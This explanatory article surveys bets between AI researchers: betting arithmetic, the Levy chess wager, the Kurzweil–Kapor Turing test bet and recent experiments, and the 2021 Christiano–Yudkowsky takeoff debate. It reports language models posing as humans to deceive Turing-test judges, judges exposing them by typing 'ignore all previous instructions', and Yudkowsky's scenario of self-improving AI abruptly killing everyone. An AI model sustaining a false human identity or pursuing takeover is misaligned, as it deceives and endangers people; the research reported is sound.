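# Bets between AI researchers on observable outcomes

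## What a bet between researchers needs and what it can show

AI researchers disagree about how fast AI will improve and how much warning the world will get before it becomes very powerful. Some have tried to make their disagreements more precise by betting on them. The practice goes back at least to a 1968 chess wager, and several bets were still open in December 2026. The best-known attempt came in 2021, when the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, in which AI visibly transforms the economy over years before any far more powerful system appears. Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff, in which AI quickly goes from having a modest economic effect to having overwhelming power.

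To bet, two researchers must name in advance an observable event that their theories lead one of them to expect more strongly than the other, and agree on how to tell whether it happened. Having to do this is usually a bigger attraction than the money.

### The parts of a bet

Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, gave a simple example of a bet in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990). John bets Mary $5, at even odds, that it will rain next Monday. They put the bet in writing and each give $5 to Frank, whom they both trust. On Tuesday the winner collects the $10.

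The proposition is the statement being bet on, including its date. Here, it is that it will rain next Monday. The stakes are the sums the two sides put up, and the odds are the ratio between them. Any odds imply a break-even probability. Someone who risks $1 to win $4 breaks even, on average, if the event happens one time in five. Hanson applied this to Alfred Wegener, whose contemporaries dismissed his theory of continental drift as impossible. If Wegener had offered to bet on his theory at 1–4 odds, he would have been publicly claiming that it had at least a 20% chance of being vindicated.

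John and Mary have no resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the proposition came true. Such rules would specify whether a minute of drizzle counts and at whose house. They also have no judge to apply the rules, since Frank only holds the money. Hanson suggested paying a local meteorologist. For scientific questions, he separated the author, who words the claims, from a judging organisation that agrees beforehand to give a verdict. Judges could award a percentage instead of all or nothing, and the possible answers could include "too vague to judge". He conceded that this last option fails when sincere opinions never converge and nobody can tell whether they will.

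He advised preferring questions close to direct observation. A claim about an AI system's score on a named test by a named date is much closer than a claim about "human-level AI", but the score is then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the two people really dispute.

### Why both sides can expect to gain

A bet can be thought of as the sale of a coupon that pays $100 if some AI result arrives by an agreed date and nothing otherwise. If researcher A gives the result a 60% chance of arriving by then and researcher B gives it 20%, the coupon is worth $60 on average to A and $20 to B.

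A expects the contract to pay out $60 on average, and B expects it to pay out $20. If B sells it to A for $40, each expects to gain $20. At a price of $30, A expects to gain $30 and B expects to gain $10. At $55, A expects to gain only $5 and B expects to gain $35. Both expect to gain at any price between $20 and $60.

In general, suppose A gives an event probability p and B gives it a lower probability q. If A buys a coupon from B for x dollars, and the coupon pays $1 if the event happens, A expects to gain p − x and B expects to gain x − q. Both gains are positive exactly when x is between q and p. They add up to p − q at any price, so negotiating the odds only changes how the expected gain is divided. Each side calculates its expected gain from its own beliefs, while the bet itself only transfers money between them.

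If two people put the probability of an outcome at 50% and 55%, they have only $5 of expected gain to divide on a coupon that pays $100 if it happens. The time they spend agreeing on the wording could easily be worth more than that. The offer of a bet can also put people off. Hanson advised declining a stranger's bet on an oddball subject, even one that looks impossible to lose, because the offer itself is evidence that the stranger may know something you don't. Theorems about trade between rational parties extend this reasoning much further.

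### Credit without money

An onlooker can also use the same two forecasts to update their trust in A and B. Suppose the onlooker starts out trusting both equally. Once the result is known, they can apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, by multiplying A's weight relative to B's by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the outcome was on A's view than on B's. If A gave the event probability p and B gave it q, the ratio is p/q if the event happens and (1−p)/(1−q) if it doesn't.

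With A at 60% and B at 20%, the event would triple A's relative weight and its absence would halve it. A factor of two is one bit of credit. Absence would therefore hand B one bit, and the event would hand A about 1.6. (Christiano's 8% and Yudkowsky's 16% for an AI result at the Mathematical Olympiad put exactly one bit on success.)

Money follows the same arithmetic if people use Kelly betting, which means staking the fraction of one's wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. *Condorcet Markets* (2023) gives that fraction as (p − x)/(1 − x) for someone with probability p who faces a lower price x, and states that the price among such bettors settles at the average of their beliefs. If A and B start with $300 each, the price is 40%, the average of 60% and 20%, so A stakes a third of the money, $100, and B stakes half, $150. If the event happens, A ends with $450 and B with $150,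 a ratio of three to one. If it doesn't, A ends with $200 and B with $400, a ratio of one to two. These ratios match the earlier credit factors. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) proves that, in general, each bettor's wealth changes exactly as Bayes' rule would change an onlooker's trust in that bettor.

In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), the statistician Glenn Shafer bases an approach to testing on the link between bets and evidence. In his terms, a betting score is a likelihood ratio. Successive scores multiply, so their logarithms add, which is why we count in bits.

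Before the result is known, A can work out how much credit to expect if A's own view is correct:

p·log₂(p/q) + (1−p)·log₂((1−p)/(1−q))

This is positive whenever p and q differ. B can do the same sum with the roles swapped and will also expect to come out ahead, just as both expected to make money. The size of the expected credit varies enormously with the gap between the forecasts:

| Forecasts | A's relative weight if the event happens | A's relative weight if it does not | Expected evidence on A's view | Expected evidence on B's view |
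|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 90%, B 50% | × 1.8 | × 0.2 | 0.53 bits | 0.74 bits |
| A 55%, B 50% | × 1.1 | × 0.9 | 0.007 bits | 0.007 bits |

The first gap is eight times as wide as the second, but on A's view the expected evidence is over seventy times as large, because for forecasts near 50% evidence grows roughly with the square of the gap. On average, A would need about two independent questions of the first kind to earn one bit from B, or about 140 of the second. Two researchers can therefore disagree sharply about 2040 and learn almost nothing about who is right from next year's results, if both give those results roughly even odds.

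The scheme also rewards honesty, because A gets the highest expected credit in bits by announcing the probability A really believes. But it only measures how the two forecasts compare. If A and B both gave an event 5% and it happens, neither gains on the other, however poor both forecasts were.

### The case for betting

Hanson thought universities reward academics more for telling a good story than for being right, so he proposed markets in scientific claims, which he called "idea futures". An earlier precedent dates from around 1651, when chemical physicians, shut out of teaching in the British medical schools, challenged the established doctors to a bet of 300 florins. They would divide 200 or 500 poor patients by lot, treat half each, and count the funerals. In Hanson's story about Wegener, a public offer to bet similarly prevents the geologists from winning by ignoring him. They must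 either let his 20% stand or bet money to push it down.

There is some evidence that prediction markets work in science. Camerer and colleagues ran one on 21 social-science studies before trying to replicate them, and it forecast very well which would hold up, according to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018). That market had many traders and a clear test at the end, so it is weaker evidence about a $100 bet between two researchers. Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objected that most people in such a market have run no experiment and contribute only their opinions. The objection is also correct for a two-person bet, but it is fairly harmless there because people learn about nature from the outcome rather than from the agreed odds. The bet records beforehand how much each side expected the outcome to show.

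Alex Tabarrok, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, made the case for betting on one's claims in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). Nate Silver, whose election model then put the odds of Barack Obama's re-election at between 3 and 4 to 1, had offered a critic a bet, and the public editor of the New York Times disapproved. Tabarrok argued that a bet costs a bluffer more than it costs someone who means what he says, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. He answered the worry that a bet would give Silver a stake in Obama's victory by arguing that Silver should be happy to take either side at his own model's odds, so a coin flip could decide which side he took.

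Choosing sides by coin toss removes the partisan interest. But when the coupon has a fixed size, it also removes the penalty for a bad forecast, because on average the gain from one side cancels the loss from the other. Letting the critic choose the side keeps the penalty.

*The Bettor's Oath* (2012), by Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist, is a rule of conduct that requires a person whose claim is challenged to bet on it, refine it or take it back. It also requires bettors to state any caveats when they make the bet, not after losing it, which may be the more useful requirement.

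Caplan's bet with Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger, shows why. A reader recalled that Cowen had given 10-to-1 odds against US unemployment falling below 5% at any point in twenty years. It did so within a few years. Cowen then pointed to weak wage data and argued that Caplan's broader belief, that labour markets return to normal quickly, was still in doubt. He added that betting locks people into positions, makes them root for an outcome and turns the result into a matter of status. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that being locked in means having stated a position clearly, that rooting does no harm unless a bettor can make the outcome worse, and that losing a bet doesn't prove a theory wrong but is a reason to trust it less.

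Both men have a point about wages. Unemployment was a proxy, and Cowen may well have been right that it missed something, but he would have been far more convincing had he mentioned wages before the bet. Caplan's exception about rooting applies more widely in AI than in economics, since some AI researchers build the systems they would be betting on.

Caplan doesn't claim much for a single bet. In *What a Bet Shows* (2017), he compared it to one tennis match and compared a betting record to a ranking. His own record was then 14 wins out of 14. But a win count shows very little without the odds, which the comparison leaves out. Suppose Caplan had put each of 14 independent outcomes at 90% and his opponents had put them at 50%. Under the credit formula, 14 wins would multiply his relative weight by about 3,700. If his opponents had been at 85%, the same record would multiply it by only 2.2,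 barely more than one bit. Several of his readers made a related complaint, that he tends to bet on the status quo and finds people willing to give him good odds on it.

### Whether a bet reveals a belief

The economist Noah Smith liked the idea of betting but argued in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) that a bet may not show what the bettor believes. He had bet Brad DeLong, at 50 to 1, that US inflation would go over 5% by July 2015. An observer might infer that Smith put the chance above 2%. But Smith had also bet Patrick Chovanec that inflation would stay under 5%, and had given him only 25 to 1. The stakes were pizza dinners. If inflation took off, Smith would win 50 dinners from DeLong and owe Chovanec 25. If it didn't, he would lose one and win one, and so break even. He said he made the first bet largely to publicise how low inflation was and to have an excuse to visit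 a good pizzeria.

Smith makes a general point that is standard in finance: one can't infer a person's beliefs from one asset without seeing the rest of their portfolio, which may include non-financial interests. In the LessWrong thread *Bets do not necessarily reveal beliefs*, a reader gave the example of Stephen Hawking, who bet against the existence of black holes after years of studying them. If they turned out not to exist, winning the bet would be some consolation for the wasted work. An AI researcher whose salary and reputation depend on rapid progress has a similar reason to bet on slow progress.

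Tabarrok answered in *Bets and Beliefs* (2013) that hedges like Smith's are rarely available, because the world has far more possible states than tradable assets. He had once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a particular question, and he could not have offset that bet in any market. Caplan replied in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that people mentally separate different parts of their affairs. Their investments hardly change while their opinions change daily, so the way to learn what someone thinks about inflation is to get them to bet on it.

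Cowen countered on Marginal Revolution that if people give so little attention to their overall holdings, they also don't care about the stakes of a small bet, and they make it for the fun of taking sides, as a sports fan would. IOUs for pizza fit that description well. Smith's case seems possible but rare in its pure form, because a proposition that bettors write themselves seldom has a matching contract elsewhere. A hedge against one's own career, like Hawking's, is harder to rule out.

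Refusals are harder still to interpret. Caplan wrote in *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* (2021) that people who won't bet at all know, deep down, that they don't know what they are talking about. Scott Sumner, an economist who mostly agrees with Caplan's bets, explained on Econlib in 2024 why he makes none himself. He had put Donald Trump's chance of winning that year's election at 75% when betting markets had it at about 60% to 65%, so by the arithmetic above he could expect to gain $10 to $15 on each $100 coupon. He didn't think a small win was worth the trouble of opening an account, and a large bet would have risked money he shares with his wife. Betting with strangers also raised the problem of getting paid.

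A risk-averse person can believe a forecast and still decline to bet on it. But Hanson found it hard to imagine a debater so risk-averse that they couldn't spare $10 a year to build up a record. He allowed one exception, which is close to some forecasts about AI. Few people would bet that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, even if they believed it. In *Why Do Bets Look Bad?* he added social reasons not to bet, including that an offer to bet can look confrontational or greedy. In *Some points on betting*, Eli Dourado argued that people already depend heavily on their own success, which gives them a reason not to take on more risk. He thought the prospect of winning should often outweigh that reason, so an observer can still learn something from a refusal.

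Researchers can avoid most of these problems by writing down probabilities without staking money. Wealth, hedges and unpaid debts then no longer matter, and the credit formulas need only the two probabilities. But this also removes most of Tabarrok's tax, since a bluffer can lose only reputation.

Cowen also worried that an obligation to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan replied in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that the tax would fall on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down under constructive criticism. Dourado was less sure, because people might retreat to conventional opinions to avoid challenges. The effect depends largely on the odds. At even money, someone who gives an idea a 20% chance of being true should expect to lose money by betting on it, however valuable the idea would be if true. At 1–4 odds, where they risk $1 to win $4, they can bet on the idea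 while claiming only a 20% chance, and critics can decide whether that is too high.

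## Two early wagers: computer chess in 1968 and the Turing test in 2002

The 1968 chess wager began at a party in August, during an AI conference in Edinburgh. David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of AI research, in a friendly game. McCarthy said that he couldn't beat Levy but that a computer program would be able to within ten years. In *The Levy Bet* (1982), by Levy and Monty Newborn, Levy recalls answering with a politer version of "put your money where your mouth is". He offered to bet £500, then worth $1,250, at even money. Their host, Donald Michie, took half of the bet, and McCarthy took the other half.

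This was a lot of money for Levy, who recalls in *The History of Computer Chess* that he was earning £895 a year. Other computer scientists later joined McCarthy's side, and the stake doubled to £1,000, according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence*. Levy could watch the programs improve, because from 1971 he directed the computer chess tournaments of the Association for Computing Machinery. A year before the bet ended, Creative Computing (1977) predicted that he would win.

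### The match in 1978

Levy saw no point in a formal challenge match before 1977, because no program was good enough. Once Chess 4.5 began doing well, he decided it was time "to defend the human race against the coming invasion", as he put it in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. In December 1977 he beat Kaissa, the strongest Soviet program. He played the deciding match in Toronto in August 1978 against Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, which ran on a mainframe. Levy won by 3.5 points to 1.5, with a draw counting as half a point.

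Levy's opponents conceded the bet. He concluded that he had been right about the ten years, but that programs had become far stronger than he had thought possible in 1968.

The bet was easy to settle because it had nearly everything that John and Mary's bet on rain lacked. It named one human opponent, the rules of chess decided each game, and the score decided the match. Nobody had to judge whether the program understood chess or played like a person. If no program was good enough to issue a challenge, Levy would win.

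Oddly, Levy was both a bettor and the player the programs had to beat. He knew how they played and could prepare for them. *Creative Computing* described an exhibition in which he played several programs at once, trying to get them out of their stored openings early and steering towards closed, positional games. Another player of his strength might have done worse against Chess 4.7. But the bet was about Levy, and both sides had good reason to try their hardest, so his influence on the outcome doesn't seem unfair.

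### What Levy's win left open

McCarthy was right about where computer chess was heading but set the date too early. In 1984 a panel of experts still couldn't agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Two programs, Hitech and Deep Thought, beat respected grandmasters in 1989, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Levy held the lower title of international master, so McCarthy would probably have won the same bet with a deadline of 1990.

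A single deadline does little to distinguish people who expect a result late from people who never expect it. Suppose McCarthy gave a computer win by 1978 a 60% chance, a patient optimist gave it 10%, and someone who thought computers would never manage it gave it 1%. Levy's victory multiplies the optimist's weight relative to McCarthy's by 2.25 and the sceptic's by about 2.5. It multiplies the sceptic's weight relative to the optimist's by only 1.1, although the two disagree about whether a computer would ever win. If they had also given forecasts for 1990, say 70% and 5%, a computer win by then would have favoured the optimist by a factor of 14. The people at the party could easily have written down probabilities for two or three dates.

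Deep Blue was a specialised chess machine, so its victory also didn't show that computers could do anything else. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil later described chess as a "narrow" version of the Turing test, which he thought was much harder and couldn't be passed without intelligence "at a fully human level". In 2002 he made a bet on whether a machine would pass it.

### The Turing test and the rules of the wager

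The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A human judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are human. If judges can't reliably tell which is which, the machine passes. Turing left most of the details open, including who the judges should be.

Kurzweil's opponent was Mitchell Kapor, the software entrepreneur who founded Lotus. Their wager is the first on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's public register of long-term bets. In *Bet 1* (2002), Kapor predicts that no machine will have passed the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if he wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Long Bets requires equal stakes and sends all winnings to charity, as the writer Gwern explains in *Long Bets as Charitable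 Giving Opportunity*. This removes any worry about getting paid, but because the odds had to be even, the bet doesn't show how confident each man was, and Kapor might have put the chance of a pass at 5% or at 45%.

Kurzweil wrote the rules in consultation with Kapor and published them as *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). A three-person committee oversees the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat, in person or through a representative, and those two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the foundation picks someone with a middle-ground view. The committee appoints three judges and three human participants, whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. The participants may not have any machine enhancement, including help from an external computer.

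Each judge interviews the computer and the three humans by text for two hours each. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. Everyone may invent a life story. At the end, the computer must meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must label it human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three humans.

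The ranking condition is harder to meet. If each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, a computer could convince all three judges that it was human and still fail because each ranked it third.

The rules also don't specify how many trials the computer must pass, which could decide the bet. Each session contains at least three trials, each with its own interviews and votes. Suppose the imitation is perfect, so that judges rank the candidates at random and label the lowest one a machine. The computer would pass a single trial 9 times in 16, or about 56% of the time. Over three independent trials, it would pass at least one 92% of the time, at least two 59% of the time, and all three 18% of the time. The committee can fill in missing procedures, but this one will be much easier to settle before a session than after it.

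Kurzweil wins the bet if a computer passes the test at any time before the end of 2029; otherwise Kapor wins. Kurzweil or any committee member can call an early session by paying for it, and the foundation expects to hold a final session in 2029.

### What Kapor and Kurzweil argued

Kapor thought a machine might well get a perfect score on a college admissions test or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both depend on recalling facts. He argued that conversation was different because people have bodies, senses and emotions, and learn mainly from experience. Most of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody writes it down, so a machine that learned from scanned books would never acquire it. A smart judge could expose the machine by asking about ordinary human experience. Kapor also pointed to the field's record of over-optimism, including the 1980s boom in "expert systems", programs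 that were supposed to match human specialists but turned out to work only in narrow areas.

Kurzweil based his case on exponential trends. He estimated the brain's capacity at 20 million billion operations per second (100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections each, times 200 operations per second) and expected conventional chips to reach it before 2020. He expected the software to come mostly from reverse-engineering the brain, using better scanners and eventually devices the size of blood cells sent through the capillaries. Researchers had already modelled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He thought a machine with basic language skills could educate itself by reading all of human literature. He agreed with Kapor that emotion was the hardest part, but he saw it as one more capability of the brain, and he thought a virtual body would do as well as a real one.

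Kurzweil and Kapor disagreed about whether written text contains enough of human life to imitate it, as well as about the date. The language models that now come closest to passing the test learned largely from text, without a human body or a map of the brain. That is much closer to the method Kapor rejected than to the brain-scanning programme Kurzweil expected to need first, so if Kurzweil wins, his date will have been more accurate than his explanation of how machines would pass.

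### Experiments with language models

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport describes the disagreement over whether AI has already passed the Turing test in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026). The answer depends largely on which version of the test people mean. At the University of California San Diego, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known experiments. They first reported them in 2025, then published them with a longer follow-up in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

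In the original studies, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants took turns as judge and human witness. A judge chatted for up to five minutes with a person and an AI system on a split screen, then chose which one was human. The researchers told some models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Over 1,023 games, judges picked GPT-4.5 with this persona as the human 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without the persona, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. To check that judges were paying attention, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which judges picked 23% of the time.

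Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 205 online participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. LLaMa had scored 65% with online participants in the five-minute version. The extra time may have helped the judges a little, but a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. Judges who exchanged more messages within the 15 minutes were no more accurate.

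*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), by Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen, reports a Finnish experiment with games closer in length to the wager's. Thirty-six people completed games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Judges wrote questions and saw two answers side by side, one from a person and one from ChatGPT 5.2. The researchers had predicted that judges would beat chance, because Finnish is less common in training data and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on colloquial language as a sign that the writer was human did particularly badly.

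The model had also written its own role instructions after reading the description of the game given to the human players. This is some evidence that newer models depend less on a persona written by a researcher. But 33 decided verdicts are too few to show that judges were guessing, since they are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 69%. The games also moved more slowly than their length suggests, averaging only about five questions each.

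| | Wager | Jones and Bergen, longer study | Segersven and Henttonen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Three, chosen by the committee | Paid online participants | Volunteers from a university database |
| Humans beside the machine | Three | One | One |
| Interview | Two hours of live chat with each candidate | 15 minutes of live chat with both at once | 30 to 100 minutes of written questions and answers |
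| Pass mark | Two of three judges label it human, and it ranks level with or above two of the three humans | Judges do no better than chance | Judges do no better than chance |

Two other recent tests follow the wager's rules less closely. Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) picked out the real human discussion 61% of the time, but they read finished group conversations and couldn't ask questions. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time. Speech may well be harder to fake than text, but the wager allows only text.

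The wager's test differs most from the San Diego studies in length. A judge in the wager spends eight hours on one trial, compared with 15 minutes in the longer San Diego study. Kurzweil doubted that about 15 minutes would be enough in his episode of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. Jones and Bergen also suggest testing for an hour or more, recruiting experts as judges and paying people for correct answers.

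The choice of judges may matter nearly as much. In the San Diego studies, most judges made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. The most accurate were the few who typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Kapor's side would presumably want judges who know these methods. But participants who knew about language models or often used chatbots were not reliably better, so ordinary expertise may not help much.

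The evidence so far on Kapor's argument about experience is mixed. Jones and Bergen found that questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, probably because people have written so much about them. That counts against his claim that this knowledge isn't in books. But Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. In their own experiment, judges who looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, were right somewhat more often than wrong. A specialist who questions a model for two hours might still find gaps that don't show in a five-minute conversation with a stranger.

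Kurzweil's claim that no set of tricks could pass the test looks weaker because changing the persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making the model any more intelligent. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models were winning by making mistakes a human would make. Judges often treated ignorance as a sign of humanity, so a model has to avoid displaying much of its knowledge. A properly run two-hour test would be harder to pass this way, but it would still measure resemblance to a person, which is no longer a good proxy for intelligence. Christiano and Yudkowsky rejected the Turing test as a betting topic in 2021.

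### Where the wager stands in late 2026

The bet is still open. The Long Bets page showed no outcome in April 2026, and there has been no public sign of an official session or a concession since. Kurzweil has been careful about claiming an early win. When the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, he disagreed, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that he expected a long period of dubious claims. In September 2026 he still stood by his forecast for 2029, according to the Hungarian site itmania.hu.

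Forecasters differ widely on who will win. In October 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass under the wager's terms before 2030, on Matthew Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), which had 525 forecasters. A month later, on the play-money prediction market Manifold, the chance was 52% to 55% on related questions listed beside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*.

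Doubts about whether anyone will enter a suitable model may explain some of that gap. One commenter on the Manifold question *AGI When?* argued that nobody will train an AI to lie as well as the rules require, so Kurzweil should lose under the bet's literal terms. Another worry there was that Kapor might win because the machine was too obviously clever to be human. The San Diego results weaken the objection about training, since a written persona was enough in 15-minute conversations. But companies have good reasons not to build a system that can keep up a false identity for two hours, and somebody still has to form the committee, find the judges and provide the computer. If this isn't done before the end of 2029, Kapor wins, even if a machine that could have passed already exists.

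## The 2021 takeoff debate and the bets that failed

Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on what to test even though they disagreed about nearly everything else, but Christiano and Yudkowsky had more trouble. In the autumn of 2021 they spent many hours on the chat service Discord looking for an event that one of them thought more likely than the other did. They considered about a dozen candidates, and none became a bet at the time, though a later exchange produced a small one about the Mathematical Olympiad. The chat logs are public, so anyone can see where each proposal failed.

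### Two forecasts of takeoff

The dispute goes back to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, which the blogger Scott Alexander retells in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Hanson expected AI to change the world the way farming and industry did, with inventions building on one another over decades. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had roughly human-level AI, more computing power and the AI's own help would make it superintelligent within a few hours to a few years. Hanson also thought the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains, which looked less likely as machine learning advanced. Christiano took over the gradualist side with his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*.

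Christiano's central forecast is that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, nearly seven times today's rate. According to Alexander, however, Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

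Christiano's reasoning is mostly economic. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone can build a slightly worse one that is still very valuable. If a company could build an AI able to take over the world, another company could have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that only transformed it, and collected six months of huge profits. Christiano accepts that technologies sometimes improve suddenly, but he thinks this happens mainly in fields where few people are working. He expects AI to be one of the most crowded industries by the time it is close to transforming the world.

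Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until AI abruptly killed everyone. He thought regulators and slow institutions would keep most of AI's benefits out of the economy. He pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait was bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He thought any AI powerful enough to ignore the bureaucracy could also end the world.

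Yudkowsky also thought that small improvements could have sudden effects. In a nuclear pile, each atom that splits causes, on average, a certain number of others to split. If that average is 0.999, the reaction dies out, but if it is 1.001, about 22,000 times as many atoms are splitting after 10,000 rounds. He thought an AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold. His favourite precedent was the step from chimpanzees to humans. The two species' brains are built in nearly the same way, but their effects on the world are vastly different. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful and would make any easy improvements early.

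Alexander wrote that the worlds these two forecasts describe "look the same until you are dead". The forecasts contradict each other about the last few years before superintelligence but hardly differ about the next two or three years.

### Why Christiano asked for bets

Yudkowsky and Christiano began talking on the evening of 14 September 2021, just after Yudkowsky had written a scathing commentary on the 2018 essay. In it, he said that the sort of person who believes such arguments "gets caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2". AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. GPT-3 was OpenAI's 2020 language model, and AlphaFold 2 was DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

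Christiano objected that nobody can say this without making some kind of prediction. He argued that if his way of thinking kept failing, Yudkowsky's must have done better and should do better again. So he invited Yudkowsky to name any quantities he liked, said he would forecast them, and expected to win on nearly all of them. He later told Yudkowsky that frustration with the "people like Paul get surprised" line was a large part of why he wanted to bet.

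They had already tried arguing about the past, and it hadn't helped. Christiano said Go programs had improved steadily since 1980 with little funding, until DeepMind arrived with a large team. He first estimated that AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program, was five or six years ahead of the old trend, then recalculated and settled on about ten. This large correction didn't change his mind, because he expected leaps in neglected fields. Yudkowsky suspected that people can always find a smooth trend once they know the outcome.

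AlphaGo isn't a forecasting success for Yudkowsky either. In a conversation with Christiano and Cotra on 21 September, he recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee and that he hadn't disagreed at the time.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that if Yudkowsky disagreed so strongly with the superforecasters about the end, he should also disagree with them about something before 2030. She said he put the chance of doom by 2030 at more than two-thirds. In November, Rob Bensinger, of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added a correction to the log, saying that Yudkowsky had never made that prediction and that the figure came from a misunderstanding of something he had said. If Yudkowsky had made the prediction, it would have been very strange for him to expect an ordinary 2025. Since he hadn't,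 Cotra's argument is weaker, although he did expect powerful AI sooner than Christiano did.

### Revenue, growth and share prices

OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that writes computer code, and Christiano used it as an example on the first evening. He expected its revenue to climb quickly to some level below $10 million a year and then double every year, which would keep it below $320 million after five doublings. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He said he might be willing to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's predicted path.

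Christiano couldn't accept that version because he also thought Codex might fail, in which case Yudkowsky would have won. Yudkowsky then suggested that Christiano should win if income followed a smooth exponential, that he himself should win if it was jumpier, and that neither should win if it stagnated. He asked how they would quantify that, but neither answered, and each gave a reason why income was a poor proxy. Christiano worried that programmers might adopt the tools slowly even if the tools' abilities jumped, which would be unfair to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky worried that competition would keep the companies' earnings far below the value of what they sold.

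This failure looks the easiest to fix. They needed to define "jumpy" with a number, such as revenue more than quadrupling within a year. Christiano later suggested almost the same test, crediting Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder. It would take ten quantities and count how many had a year with four times more change than any earlier year. By then they were no longer discussing the Codex bet.

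He also proposed a bet that global output would grow by 10% in a single year before the world ended. Growth had recently been running at 3% to 4%. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic, but said that 10% growth clearly due to AI would sound much more like Christiano's forecast than his own. Christiano saw that only he could ever collect on the bet, since he could win in any year and Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended. Bets on catastrophe generally raise such problems.

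A deadline would have been of limited help. Suppose Christiano had given 10% growth by 2035 a 30% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 5%. The odds favoring Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's would rise sixfold if it happened, but if it didn't, the odds would shift toward Yudkowsky by a factor of only 1.36, which is less than half a bit of evidence after a 14-year wait.

Share prices are easy for anyone to check. Christiano predicted that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would lose the tenfold markup he thought it was charging, and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He was willing to use the chip manufacturer TSMC for comparison. He had made a similar bet with his own money the year before and lost, because his other chip stocks rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. Yudkowsky had no competing forecast, so Christiano had nobody to bet against. Yudkowsky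 thought people should be impressed if Christiano beat the market, but he pointed out that a comparison of two stocks is noisy and that TSMC carries the extra risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

### Benchmarks and trends

Yudkowsky made one proposal himself, predicting that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating the best humans at it. He thought AI had already made that jump faster in Go than in chess. Christiano said he was totally into it and asked him to name a domain.

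Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet about AI coding. Chess and Go have Elo ratings, which put people and programs on the same scale, and the programs play whole games, whereas a coding model does only part of a programmer's job. Christiano suggested timing how long AI took to get from the work of a $50,000-a-year engineer to the work of a $500,000-a-year one. Yudkowsky thought that would suit him very well. But Christiano also expected this to take years, rather than the decades that comparable progress had taken in chess and Go, so both men were predicting a shorter interval.

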